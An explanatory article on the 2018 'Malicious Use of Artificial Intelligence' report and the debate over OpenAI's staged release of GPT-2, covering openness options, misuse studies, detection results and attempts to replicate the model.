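# The 2018 "Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" Report and the Debate over Publishing Machine-Learning Research

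## What the 2018 report said and what it asked of researchers

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, is a report of about 100 pages on how criminals, terrorists and governments could use artificial intelligence (AI) to do deliberate harm, and on what researchers and policymakers could do about it. *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018) counts 26 authors from 14 institutions. Most of the report concerns hacking, drones, surveillance and propaganda. A few pages discuss whether researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems improve at a task through experience, should go on publishing nearly everything they find. In 2018 these researchers usually posted their papers online for anyone to read, often with the source code. The report asked whether some results should be delayed, released in part or not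 released at all. The question became a practical one a year later, when OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory that employed three of the report's authors, withheld a language model called GPT-2.

### Origin and scope

The report grew out of a workshop titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge chaired it. They invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement, according to the Cambridge centre. On the first day participants discussed threats and then defences. On the second, a smaller group agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors wrote a draft, sent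 it to the participants and some outside experts for comment, and published the report a year later with a note that not every participant endorsed it. Partly because of this history, the report is a research agenda, and much of its long appendix consists of questions.

The back cover lists the two universities and their institutes, OpenAI, the Center for a New American Security (a US national-security think-tank) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. These organizations had different reasons for taking part. EFF, for instance, wrote that it was particularly worried about running important machine-learning systems on inherently insecure computers.

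Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, and only cases in which someone sets out to undermine another's security. They excluded accidents because a separate literature on AI safety dealt with them. They also excluded mass unemployment and other indirect effects, as well as the danger that developers racing one another would neglect safety, though they called these indirect and competitive threats real and urgent.

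### The threat argument

The argument starts from the claim that AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it can be used for both good and harm. A program that searches software for flaws helps both the defenders and the attackers of a system. A drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. Brundage and colleagues infer that AI researchers may not be able to simply avoid work that others could use to cause harm.

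Several other properties make this worrying. AI systems are often efficient, meaning a trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable, meaning more computing power or more copies get more of the task done. They also spread quickly, because software and scientific papers are easier to get than drones or powerful computers. In 2018, other groups often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks. Automation lets attackers stay anonymous and keep a psychological distance from their victims. The systems also have weaknesses of their own, such as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them. For example, changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign can make a driverless car mistake it for something else.

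"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicts three changes from these properties unless adequate defences are developed. Existing threats would expand, because automating skilled work makes attacks cheaper, so more people could attack, more often, and more targets would be worth attacking. New threats would arise, either because AI can do things people cannot, such as imitate a stranger's voice convincingly or steer every drone in a swarm, or because attackers can fool the AI systems that defenders have deployed. The typical attack would also become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, and would more often exploit flaws in AI systems.

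Spear phishing is the report's main example. Ordinary phishing sends the same deceptive message to many people, and it makes money despite a tiny success rate because each message costs almost nothing. In spear phishing, the attacker studies one person, finds out who their friends and colleagues are, and writes a message that seems to come from one of them. This works much better but takes skilled labour, so the attacker can do it only to a few valuable targets.

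Automation can remove this trade-off between reaching many people and deceiving them well. An attacker profits on average from sending a message when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost of preparing it. Suppose a tailored message takes $50 of labour and works one time in twenty, so that only victims who would yield more than $1,000 are worth targeting. If software does the research and writing for five cents, and the message works just as often, that threshold falls to one dollar. The attacker may not even need to speak the victims' language.

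In 2018 this was a forecast with little evidence behind it. Brundage and colleagues cited researchers at the security company ZeroFox, who built a fully automated system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests and got a high rate of clicks on a link that could have been malicious. They also mentioned Russian hackers who had sent tailored messages with malware to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, possibly without any automation. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but added that investigators would struggle to distinguish such an attack from one that used human labour or simple scripts. They did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run, since spam filters and malware detectors scale just as well.

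### What the authors recommended

The report makes four general recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and should not impede research unless the benefits are in proportion.
- Researchers and engineers should take dual use seriously, let the possibility of misuse influence their priorities and norms, and contact the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application.
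- The field should identify best practices in areas with more mature methods, such as computer security, and import them where they fit.
- More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society, businesses, national-security experts and the general public.

The second of these recommendations places the greatest demands on researchers, but the report's examples of it are mild: offering expertise to policymakers and thinking about possible applications before choosing a project. The report discusses withholding results separately, as a topic for further research.

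### Degrees of openness

Brundage and colleagues begin with the benefits of openness, which lets researchers collaborate and build on each other's work and helps turn theoretical progress into many applications. But they also say that sharing every new capability by default gives malicious people better tools, so they ask whether researchers might sometimes withhold a finding or delay publishing it.

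A diagram in the report's appendix arranges the options for publishing research on a scale of openness. The least open option is a vague description of an achievement. Readers learn that the thing is possible, but they still have to work out the method, write the program, gather data and pay for the computing. Pseudocode, an outline of an algorithm's steps in semi-ordinary language, saves them much of the work of finding the method. Source code saves them the programming as well, although many groups publish it without the hyperparameters, the settings that make training succeed, and finding those again takes skill and computing time. The most open option is to release source code, tutorials and the trained model itself. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without having to train it.

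Each step towards openness therefore lowers the skill, and usually the computing power, that another person needs to reproduce the capability. Disclosing less makes misuse harder, but it also slows research and obstructs legitimate uses. The diagram is schematic and not based on measurements. The report suggests that openness may have several dimensions, and it leaves open whether anyone can say in general how much skill a given kind of disclosure saves.

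### Three ways to publish less

Brundage and colleagues sketch three partly overlapping mechanisms. The first is pre-publication risk assessment, in which researchers judge what harm a capability could do if it became widely available, then decide whether to publish it and in how much detail. They suggest starting with areas of special concern, such as work on digital security or on attacks against machine-learning systems. Their example is software that copies a chosen person's voice, which the company Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer as a service. Criminals could use such software for fraud and disinformation, but security researchers could use an open version to test defences.

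The report openly questions whether anyone can tell in advance, with high confidence, which capabilities are ripe for abuse, and whether such reviews would be premature while few critical systems relied on AI. It also says that the harm to science would depend on how many papers are restricted. Restricting only a handful, as in biotechnology, would do little harm, but if restriction became common, the field would need institutions to balance everyone's interests, perhaps bodies that hold a paper back until safeguards exist while its authors keep the credit for being first.

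Under the second mechanism, central access, people use a capability through a provider's service and never receive the code or the model. Companies already sold image recognition this way in 2018. The provider can limit how fast customers use the service, which hampers attacks that depend on volume, and can forbid malicious use in its terms, which gives it a legal remedy. The report lists several weaknesses. A customer may be able to copy a model by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs, a technique known as model extraction. Well-intentioned researchers lose access to the underlying technology along with the bad actors. Cheaper computing may in time let outsiders build the same thing themselves. The arrangement also concentrates power in the providers, whose own staff could misuse it. Some workshop participants considered concentration of power the greatest threat from AI, but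 the report does not pursue the objection because threats of that sort were outside its scope.

The third mechanism, selective sharing, means giving a risky result only to people or organisations that meet set criteria. These might include having established security routines or accepting random inspections by one another or by an agreed third party. Cybersecurity has a rough equivalent in its Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies tell each other about attacks. A tool that could automate hacking might go first to trusted groups, which would use it to find and fix flaws, and it would be published if they concluded that wider release was harmless. Even on an optimistic view, this provides only part of the benefit of open source, where many more people examine the work. The report leaves open who would qualify, what members would share, and how rival organisations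 would come to trust one another.

### Precedents in computer security, biology and cryptography

Much of this came from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a product commonly practise responsible disclosure. They tell those who can fix it before telling the public, and the two sides negotiate how much time to allow for a repair. Researchers also often publish a proof of concept but withhold a fully working exploit. Brundage wanted machine-learning researchers to consider something similar. In Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018), an interview two months after the report's publication, he gave the example of someone who discovers how to fool a commercial system running driverless cars.

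Warning the manufacturer works well in that case, because the carmaker can act on the warning. It works less well for a general capability such as voice synthesis, where no single vendor can issue a repair. The report raises part of this problem when it asks whom a researcher should notify, how much notice is enough, and what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system.

Biology offered an example of scientists restraining themselves. In 1974, researchers published a letter calling for a temporary ban on two types of experiment with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources). A conference at Asilomar, in California, then refined the ban and partly lifted it, as *Trust in Science* recounts. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists, not governments, organised the Asilomar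 meeting of 24 to 27 February 1975. Brundage and colleagues likewise stress the part leading researchers played. But the Asilomar scientists were deciding which experiments to perform and how to contain them, not whether to publish the results of work already done.

That question came up in the debate over gain-of-function research, in which biologists make an organism more dangerous in order to understand a threat. In 2011 two teams had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. Few people had ever caught the virus, but more than half of them had died. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full because it judged that the benefits did not justify the security risk, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It recommended leaving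 out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not legally enforce this, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It changed its advice after reviewing revised versions, and both papers came out in 2012.

Brundage and colleagues held up the gain-of-function debate as a model of healthy discussion, but did not claim that it had reached an answer. It still has not reached one that satisfies biologists, and deciding in advance which studies count as dangerous remains difficult even though the field has half a century's practice. In 2026 the US government moved to end gain-of-function research that it considers dangerous, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the new policy's vague wording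 will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

Governments had run into serious difficulties when they tried to control the export of encryption algorithms and network-security tools, notably through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of arms and dual-use goods. Brundage and colleagues took this as a warning for AI, which they thought closely resembled cryptography. Both consist of algorithms, which are immaterial and run on general-purpose computers, and both have many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. Governments might therefore turn to export controls for AI by default, and Brundage and colleagues thought they should avoid this, or at least proceed very cautiously.

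### How far the authors went

The report made few commitments about publishing research, and described its aim as fostering discussion "rather than propose a specific solution". It is firmer elsewhere. The executive summary calls for reimagining the norms and institutions around openness, and a later chapter urges people to analyse new openness models at once and to experiment with them where appropriate. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), published the day the report launched, listed risk assessments and selective sharing as "potential solutions". In Wired, Simonite's *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid* (2018) told readers that AI researchers needed to attend to the heavy moral burdens of their work. The chapter on openness asks only whether, when and how to publish less, though a reader of the summary or the news coverage could easily take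 the report for a call to do so.

The authors also wrote that limiting the spread of code would not fully prevent misuse on its own, since some researchers would not comply and well-resourced attackers could steal what they wanted. They had more hope of hindering less capable attackers if limits were combined with other measures, such as more secure systems and better-informed policymakers. They cited a case that arose while they were writing. Late in 2017 people began using face-swapping software to make fake pornographic videos, and Reddit and other websites cracked down on the videos and on discussion of the technique. The crackdown did not fully succeed, but the authors thought it had likely at least slowed the spread among less sophisticated users.

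Brundage and colleagues also wrote that concerns about misuse must not become an excuse for more secrecy than the danger requires, for example to protect a company's competitive position. When AI researchers withheld results in 2018, they usually did so to protect intellectual property or to keep a rival from publishing first, and a laboratory with such motives could now cite public safety instead. The report said that anyone who adopted a more closed practice should state the reasons publicly so that others could judge them.

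## The case for caution and the staged release of GPT-2

### From the report to OpenAI's decision

In April 2018, two months after the malicious-use report came out, OpenAI published a Charter setting out its principles. OpenAI published most of its research at the time, but it wrote in the Charter that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

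Ten months later, OpenAI applied that sentence of its Charter to GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications*, the post that announced the model on 14 February 2019, quoted the sentence and said that OpenAI would not release the full model. It called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who had helped write the 2018 report, were among the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement. Brundage had moved from Oxford to OpenAI in the meantime. Rebecca Crootof and Allan Dafoe, who had also helped write the report, commented on drafts of the announcement.

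The report's ideas also overlap with those behind the GPT-2 release. The report had discussed responsible disclosure, among other security practices, for AI, and OpenAI had written in 2018 that researchers should consider adopting such practices in their own work. When OpenAI withheld the model, it also explained its reasons publicly, as Brundage and colleagues had asked.

The report may not have caused the decision. OpenAI described its Charter as a strategy refined over two years, so the laboratory's thinking may have shaped the report as much as the reverse. The report also never recommended withholding language models. It is safer to say that some of the same people, holding similar views, wrote a research agenda in 2018 and acted on one of its open questions in 2019.

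### What OpenAI built and what it withheld

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. It writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text, which it collected by following links that Reddit users had rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

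Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI estimated that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI could steer the model by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write product reviews with a chosen star rating.

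The announcement lists four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, producing abusive or fake social media posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI did not say anyone had done these things with GPT-2. Its main concern was that automation would make such work much cheaper, as in the 2018 report's example of spear phishing.

What OpenAI published in February falls at several points on the 2018 report's scale of openness.

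| Item | Published in February 2019? | Place on the 2018 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Selected samples and test scores | Yes | Description of an achievement |
| Technical paper on the model and its training | Yes | Roughly pseudocode |
| Code for generating text | Yes | Source code, but only for running a model |
| Smallest model | Yes | Trained model, near the open end |
| Training code | No | Source code |
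| Three larger models | No | Trained model, near the open end |
| Training data | No | No place of its own |

OpenAI disclosed only about as much of the full model as pseudocode would. Outsiders knew the design and how OpenAI had chosen its web pages, but to reproduce the model they had to gather the data, write the training program and pay for the computing. They did not need a new method, because GPT-2 was largely a bigger version of GPT. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations could release one at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

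### Four releases in nine months

The February announcement gave no schedule for releasing the larger models. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In a May update, it began using the term "staged release" to mean releasing a family of models gradually, with time to study the effects of each. In November, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) retrospectively described the February release as the first stage of this process.

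In February OpenAI released the smallest model, which had 124 million parameters. (OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million.) In May it released the 355-million-parameter model, which it considered riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full one. It also believed many other groups could already train something similar. OpenAI published a large collection of sample texts from all four models so that researchers could study the output of the withheld ones. It shared the two largest models only with selected partners, an arrangement close to what the 2018 report called selective sharing.

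OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August, citing evidence both for and against doing so. In one survey, 72% of readers had judged GPT-2's news stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, and OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious. But it had found little sign of misuse, and people were using the smaller models to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, though it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change this.

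On 5 November 2019, OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Other groups had published larger language models since August, but OpenAI had kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. By then, withholding the model offered little protection. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that motivated people could rebuild it from what OpenAI had already published.

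### What the studies found

OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the larger models. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect the output of fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied the questions most closely related to misuse. Solaiman and colleagues summarise the standard agreement, which required partners to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and barred them from publishing without written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but the agreement still gave it a say over the publication of research it was using to judge its own model.

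Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch surveyed readers on how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. In the early surveys, a person first picked out the most readable samples. About 66% of readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible. For the two larger models, the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the result for real New York Times articles. Selecting samples this way was a reasonable approximation of a propagandist checking output before posting it, but the results provided little evidence about the models' typical writing.

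The follow-up study used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

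The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. One complained that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some respondents suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

OpenAI took the small gap between 6.72 and 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. This makes sense for judging how much harm one more release would add. But OpenAI used the 774-million model for comparison only because it had released that model in August, and a laboratory that always compares a model with the one just below it could approve a long series of small steps without ever considering their combined effect. The study was also limited, since it covered one news topic and everyone in the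 follow-up read machine-written text. Readers can also find a story credible without changing their minds or passing it on.

Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their own purposes. They fine-tuned it separately on white-supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts, and had each version complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" about 50 times. They compared the vocabulary of the outputs and used software to sort them by topic. The outputs grouped clearly by ideology, with some lapses. For example, one passage from the white-supremacist version attacked Christianity for several lines before it returned to attacking Islam.

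The experiment showed that a competent group with access to the model could produce propaganda in a chosen style, but not that extremists were doing so or that the text would persuade anyone. The Middlebury researchers recognised that vocabulary and topic are only rough measures of ideology.

They also ran the texts through a detector built for Grover, a similar language model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The detector missed most of the fine-tuned output but almost never flagged human writing. The researchers concluded that if it flagged even one or two per cent of a network's posts, investigators would have reasonable grounds for suspicion. That holds only if the detector wrongly flags far less than one per cent of human writing, which the sample was too small to establish. If the error rate were higher, posts from a network of real people could be flagged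 about as often.

In OpenAI's own tests, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs distinguished GPT-2's text from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest (guessing would score 50%). A more sophisticated detector reached about 95% on the largest model. Accuracy fell for short texts and depended heavily on the method for selecting among likely words, which an attacker could change.

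In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by machines. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five flags in six would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be wrong. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgment and with metadata, such as how quickly an account posts. It also published its own detector, while admitting that this could help people evade it.

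OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people talking about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or other sign that anyone was building a tool to do either. Most of these people seemed to know little about machine learning, and their discussions had declined by mid-May.

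The search of public forums is decent evidence that unskilled troublemakers were not rushing to use the smaller models. It is much weaker evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues said so, and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The search also could not show whether withholding the full model had prevented anything, because the forums would have been quiet either if the model was harmless or if the delay had worked.

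### The argument for waiting

A laboratory can reverse a decision to withhold a model, but not a decision to publish it. As Crootof (2019) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, "once released, it cannot be reined in". Since nobody can predict exactly how people will misuse a new system, a laboratory may misjudge the risk. Publishing a dangerous system is the more serious mistake because it may do permanent damage, whereas withholding a harmless one only causes delay.

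Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, explain how this happens. People with bad intentions first have to hear of a capability and believe it will help them. Then they have to turn it into a working tool with the skills they have, and they will keep using it only if it benefits them. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this progression an "access ratchet" because society can rarely reverse a step. For example, making a realistic picture of a non-existent face took technical skill for more than a year. Then websites appeared that produced one for any visitor, and people who ran fake accounts could use the pictures immediately.

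On this view, the lack of misuse so far is not very reassuring unless one also knows how close people are to being capable of it. The forum users whom OpenAI watched had heard of GPT-2 but had not built anything, and an easy-to-use tool might have changed that quickly. Publicity may itself have brought them closer to misuse, since Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussions to media coverage of the first release. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "attention hazard" for the risk that a warning about misuse will give people the idea.

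Every publication is irreversible, so irreversibility alone cannot decide whether to publish. Crootof recognised this and warned that a strict rule of precaution could become paralysing and hold back useful technology. Crootof wanted researchers to weigh how severe, likely and lasting a harm would be, and whether anyone could respond in time, against what society would lose if they did not publish. In GPT-2's case, the argument also held only until someone else released an equivalent model, because withholding GPT-2 would then no longer keep OpenAI's options open.

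Defenders of the decision therefore also stressed what others could do with the time. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested that even if a delay does not prevent misuse, it might give society time to build its defences. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who had usually favoured open release, made a similar case in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. Zelikman worried most about astroturfing, the practice of faking grassroots support. Fake comments sent to the US telecommunications regulator during the net neutrality dispute had been recognisable because they followed almost the same template. GPT-2 could be used to word each comment differently. Zelikman expected someone to copy the model within months, and thought that large companies and governments could build their own, but still wanted lawmakers to have that time.

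Researchers did use some of the time provided by the staged release. Besides the partner studies and OpenAI's detector, one group built GLTR, a tool that highlights how predictable each word in a text is. It raised the rate at which untrained readers recognised machine-written text from 54% to 72%. Some of this work would probably have happened anyway, and none of it produced a detector that met OpenAI's own standard. The delay therefore helped researchers prepare, but it is hard to say how much.

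Delay also works only while the developer keeps control of the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI at first offered only through a hosted service in 2022. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later. According to the same paper, useful research on a system's social effects generally takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

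The last argument for caution applies even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. Zelikman called the model a "good toy example" and wanted the field to develop its expectations on cases with modest stakes before it had to deal with harder ones. In a look back at 2019 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Helen Toner, who also co-wrote the 2018 report, said that people in AI policy had largely welcomed OpenAI's effort even if this particular model was "not especially risky". OpenAI was not sure it had made the right decision, but believed the field would eventually have to face the question of what to publish.

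Crootof argued for settling norms in advance because researchers who first consider the matter with a finished paper in hand are likely to favour publication without noticing their bias. The benefits of publishing are usually immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms may be distant and spread across society. Ovadya and Whittlestone pointed out that someone who expects much more powerful AI systems soon has good reason to develop release procedures early, while someone who doubts this, or doubts that restrictions will ever work, will see little point in them. They did not endorse a particular policy.

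OpenAI's example had some influence. Grover's developers initially held back their largest model, partly because of OpenAI's argument, and the companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs also limited what they released. Salesforce instead published its language model CTRL with an analysis of the model's social implications. These groups had all begun to consider misuse before publishing, but they had not agreed on a rule, and Toner did not think the field had settled on firm norms by the end of the year.

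If researchers decide that the alarm was exaggerated when laboratories practise on a mild case, they may pay less attention to the next one, and many did suspect OpenAI of seeking publicity. Crootof shared the concern, raised in the 2018 report, that safety could become a pretext for secrecy, and wanted laboratories to disclose what a withheld system can do as well as why they are withholding it. OpenAI partly did this by publishing its reasons, test scores and samples. But it had chosen the samples by hand, and most researchers could not check them because they had no access to the full model.

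## The case for open research

### Early objections

Daniel Castro, who directs the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, objected to the malicious-use report's ideas about openness the week it came out in February 2018. He told the E-Commerce Times, in *AI's Malicious Potential Front and Center in New Report* (2018), that pre-publication risk assessment, central access and selective sharing could slow AI development and mean abandoning a way of innovating that had worked. Castro accepted that AI can serve bad purposes, but said that fairly few people were trying to use it that way.

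Brundage and colleagues had already acknowledged that disclosing less slows research. Castro's other point is weaker, because the number of attackers depends on the cost of an attack, and the report had predicted that automation would lower that cost.

Few machine-learning researchers seem to have objected publicly in those weeks, perhaps because the report committed its authors to little. Many more objected a year later, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. The critics included EFF, which had co-released the 2018 report. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research organisation was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

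### Disclosure without a vendor

OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. In a critique published later that month, EFF called the analogy to computer security "fundamentally useless". EFF argued that OpenAI had no vendor to warn, because fake news exploits a weakness in society. Security researchers also expect to publish within a reasonable time, and OpenAI had given no date. EFF thought waiting would only increase the danger, since powerful institutions would rebuild the model while the public remained poorly informed.

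Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, drew a different lesson from computer security. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) compared a sudden release to a zero-day, an attack through a flaw that nobody has had time to prepare for, and did not want AI researchers to think that zero-days were acceptable. On this view, a delay can be useful even when there is no vendor to fix the flaw. OpenAI met part of EFF's objection when it published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019.

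The lack of a vendor does not necessarily favour openness either. Publishing a software flaw is useful largely because someone can then fix it. If nobody can, publication may help attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) concluded in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that openness probably has weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. EFF was right that the term OpenAI borrowed did not fit well, but this does not settle whether OpenAI should have published the model.

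### Who needs the model for defence

Howard also estimated the cost of rebuilding GPT-2, to show whom the decision would stop. OpenAI had trained the model's predecessor for a month on eight GPUs, the processors commonly used for machine learning. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed it would need 80 GPUs for a month. Renting them from Amazon would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight GPUs for around $20,000.

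A foreign government that wanted to influence an election could easily pay this, but many small organisations could not. Howard thought such a government was the most likely serious abuser, and that the only practical defence was for many people to use the same tools to identify and counter disinformation. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, made a similar complaint in VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* (2019). Anandkumar said OpenAI's approach hurt students and researchers in marginalised communities, who had the least access to resources, and did little to stop malicious people from copying the model.

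These are good reasons to doubt that withholding GPT-2 would stop a state. But "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" mainly aimed to hinder less capable attackers, and a $50,000 cost would deter many of them. Howard did not reach a verdict. Releasing the model would bring misuse sooner, and withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, provided more specific evidence that defenders need access to text generators. The team built Grover, a language model that writes and detects fake news, and trained several detectors on thousands of news articles, some written by people and some by Grover. The detector based on Grover classified 92% of articles correctly, compared with 73% for the best detector based on another model. The team concluded that Grover was the best defence against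 itself, and that releasing strong generators publicly was therefore important.

OpenAI's later results complicate this conclusion. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector based on RoBERTa was about 95% accurate on the full GPT-2, although RoBERTa is a Facebook model that has a different design and is not built to generate text. The detector had to learn from examples of GPT-2's writing, but OpenAI could publish such examples without publishing the model, and it had done so in May.

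A fixed collection of examples has limits, however. When the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, Grover's detector missed most of the output. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model the same way and train a detector on the results, while outsiders who have only samples are limited to what the developer chose to generate. OpenAI said it released the full model in November to help people detect GPT-2's output.

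### Two attempts to rebuild GPT-2

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of the full GPT-2 and planned to release it on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), Leahy estimated that the project had taken about 200 hours and €600 to €800 in cloud services. Google provided the expensive computing for free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme for researchers, which let Leahy use a machine more powerful than OpenAI's for about a week. Leahy had never worked with this kind of hardware or model, and said Google had not required a rigorous application.

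The copy turned out to be much worse than the original. Researchers often compare language models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. In *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019), Leahy reported these scores:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
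| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a word from a long passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (mostly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy thought the copy wrote worse text than even the smallest GPT-2. The earlier, better results had come from a faulty evaluation, because some test material had got into the training data. OpenAI's paper had left out some training settings, so Leahy had to guess them. He blamed the copy's lower quality on these settings and other details of the training. This fits the 2018 report's point that finding the right settings takes skill even when the method is public.

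Leahy had argued for release at length and invited people to disagree. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes Leahy extensively, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI then talked with Leahy for an hour. Leahy came to understand OpenAI's reasoning better but heard no convincing reason to withhold the model. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, persuaded Leahy to change the plan, and on 13 June Leahy announced that the copy would stay private.

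Leahy still stood by most of the original case for release, but now argued that researchers need accepted safety norms before someone builds a truly dangerous system, which Leahy expected to happen eventually. Careers and market share can depend on being first, so a laboratory that delays a release for safety reasons will lose out if others publish the same thing. Leahy concluded that researchers should respect each other's safety concerns, even when those concerns turn out to be wrong. Another concern was that someone could use the weak copy as a starting point and save much of the cost of training a better one.

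The episode is limited evidence that voluntary restraint works. The copy was known to be weak by the time Leahy decided to keep it private, so Leahy gave up little, and agreed in a later comment that the gesture was largely symbolic. The argument is a reason for one researcher to respect another's decision to withhold a model, but it does not help anyone judge whether that decision was right.

Two other students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had more success. Both were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. In August 2019, within days of OpenAI's release of the 774-million-parameter model, they and their colleagues published *OpenGPT-2*, which announced a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and put the model's weights online. They estimated the training cost at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again provided.

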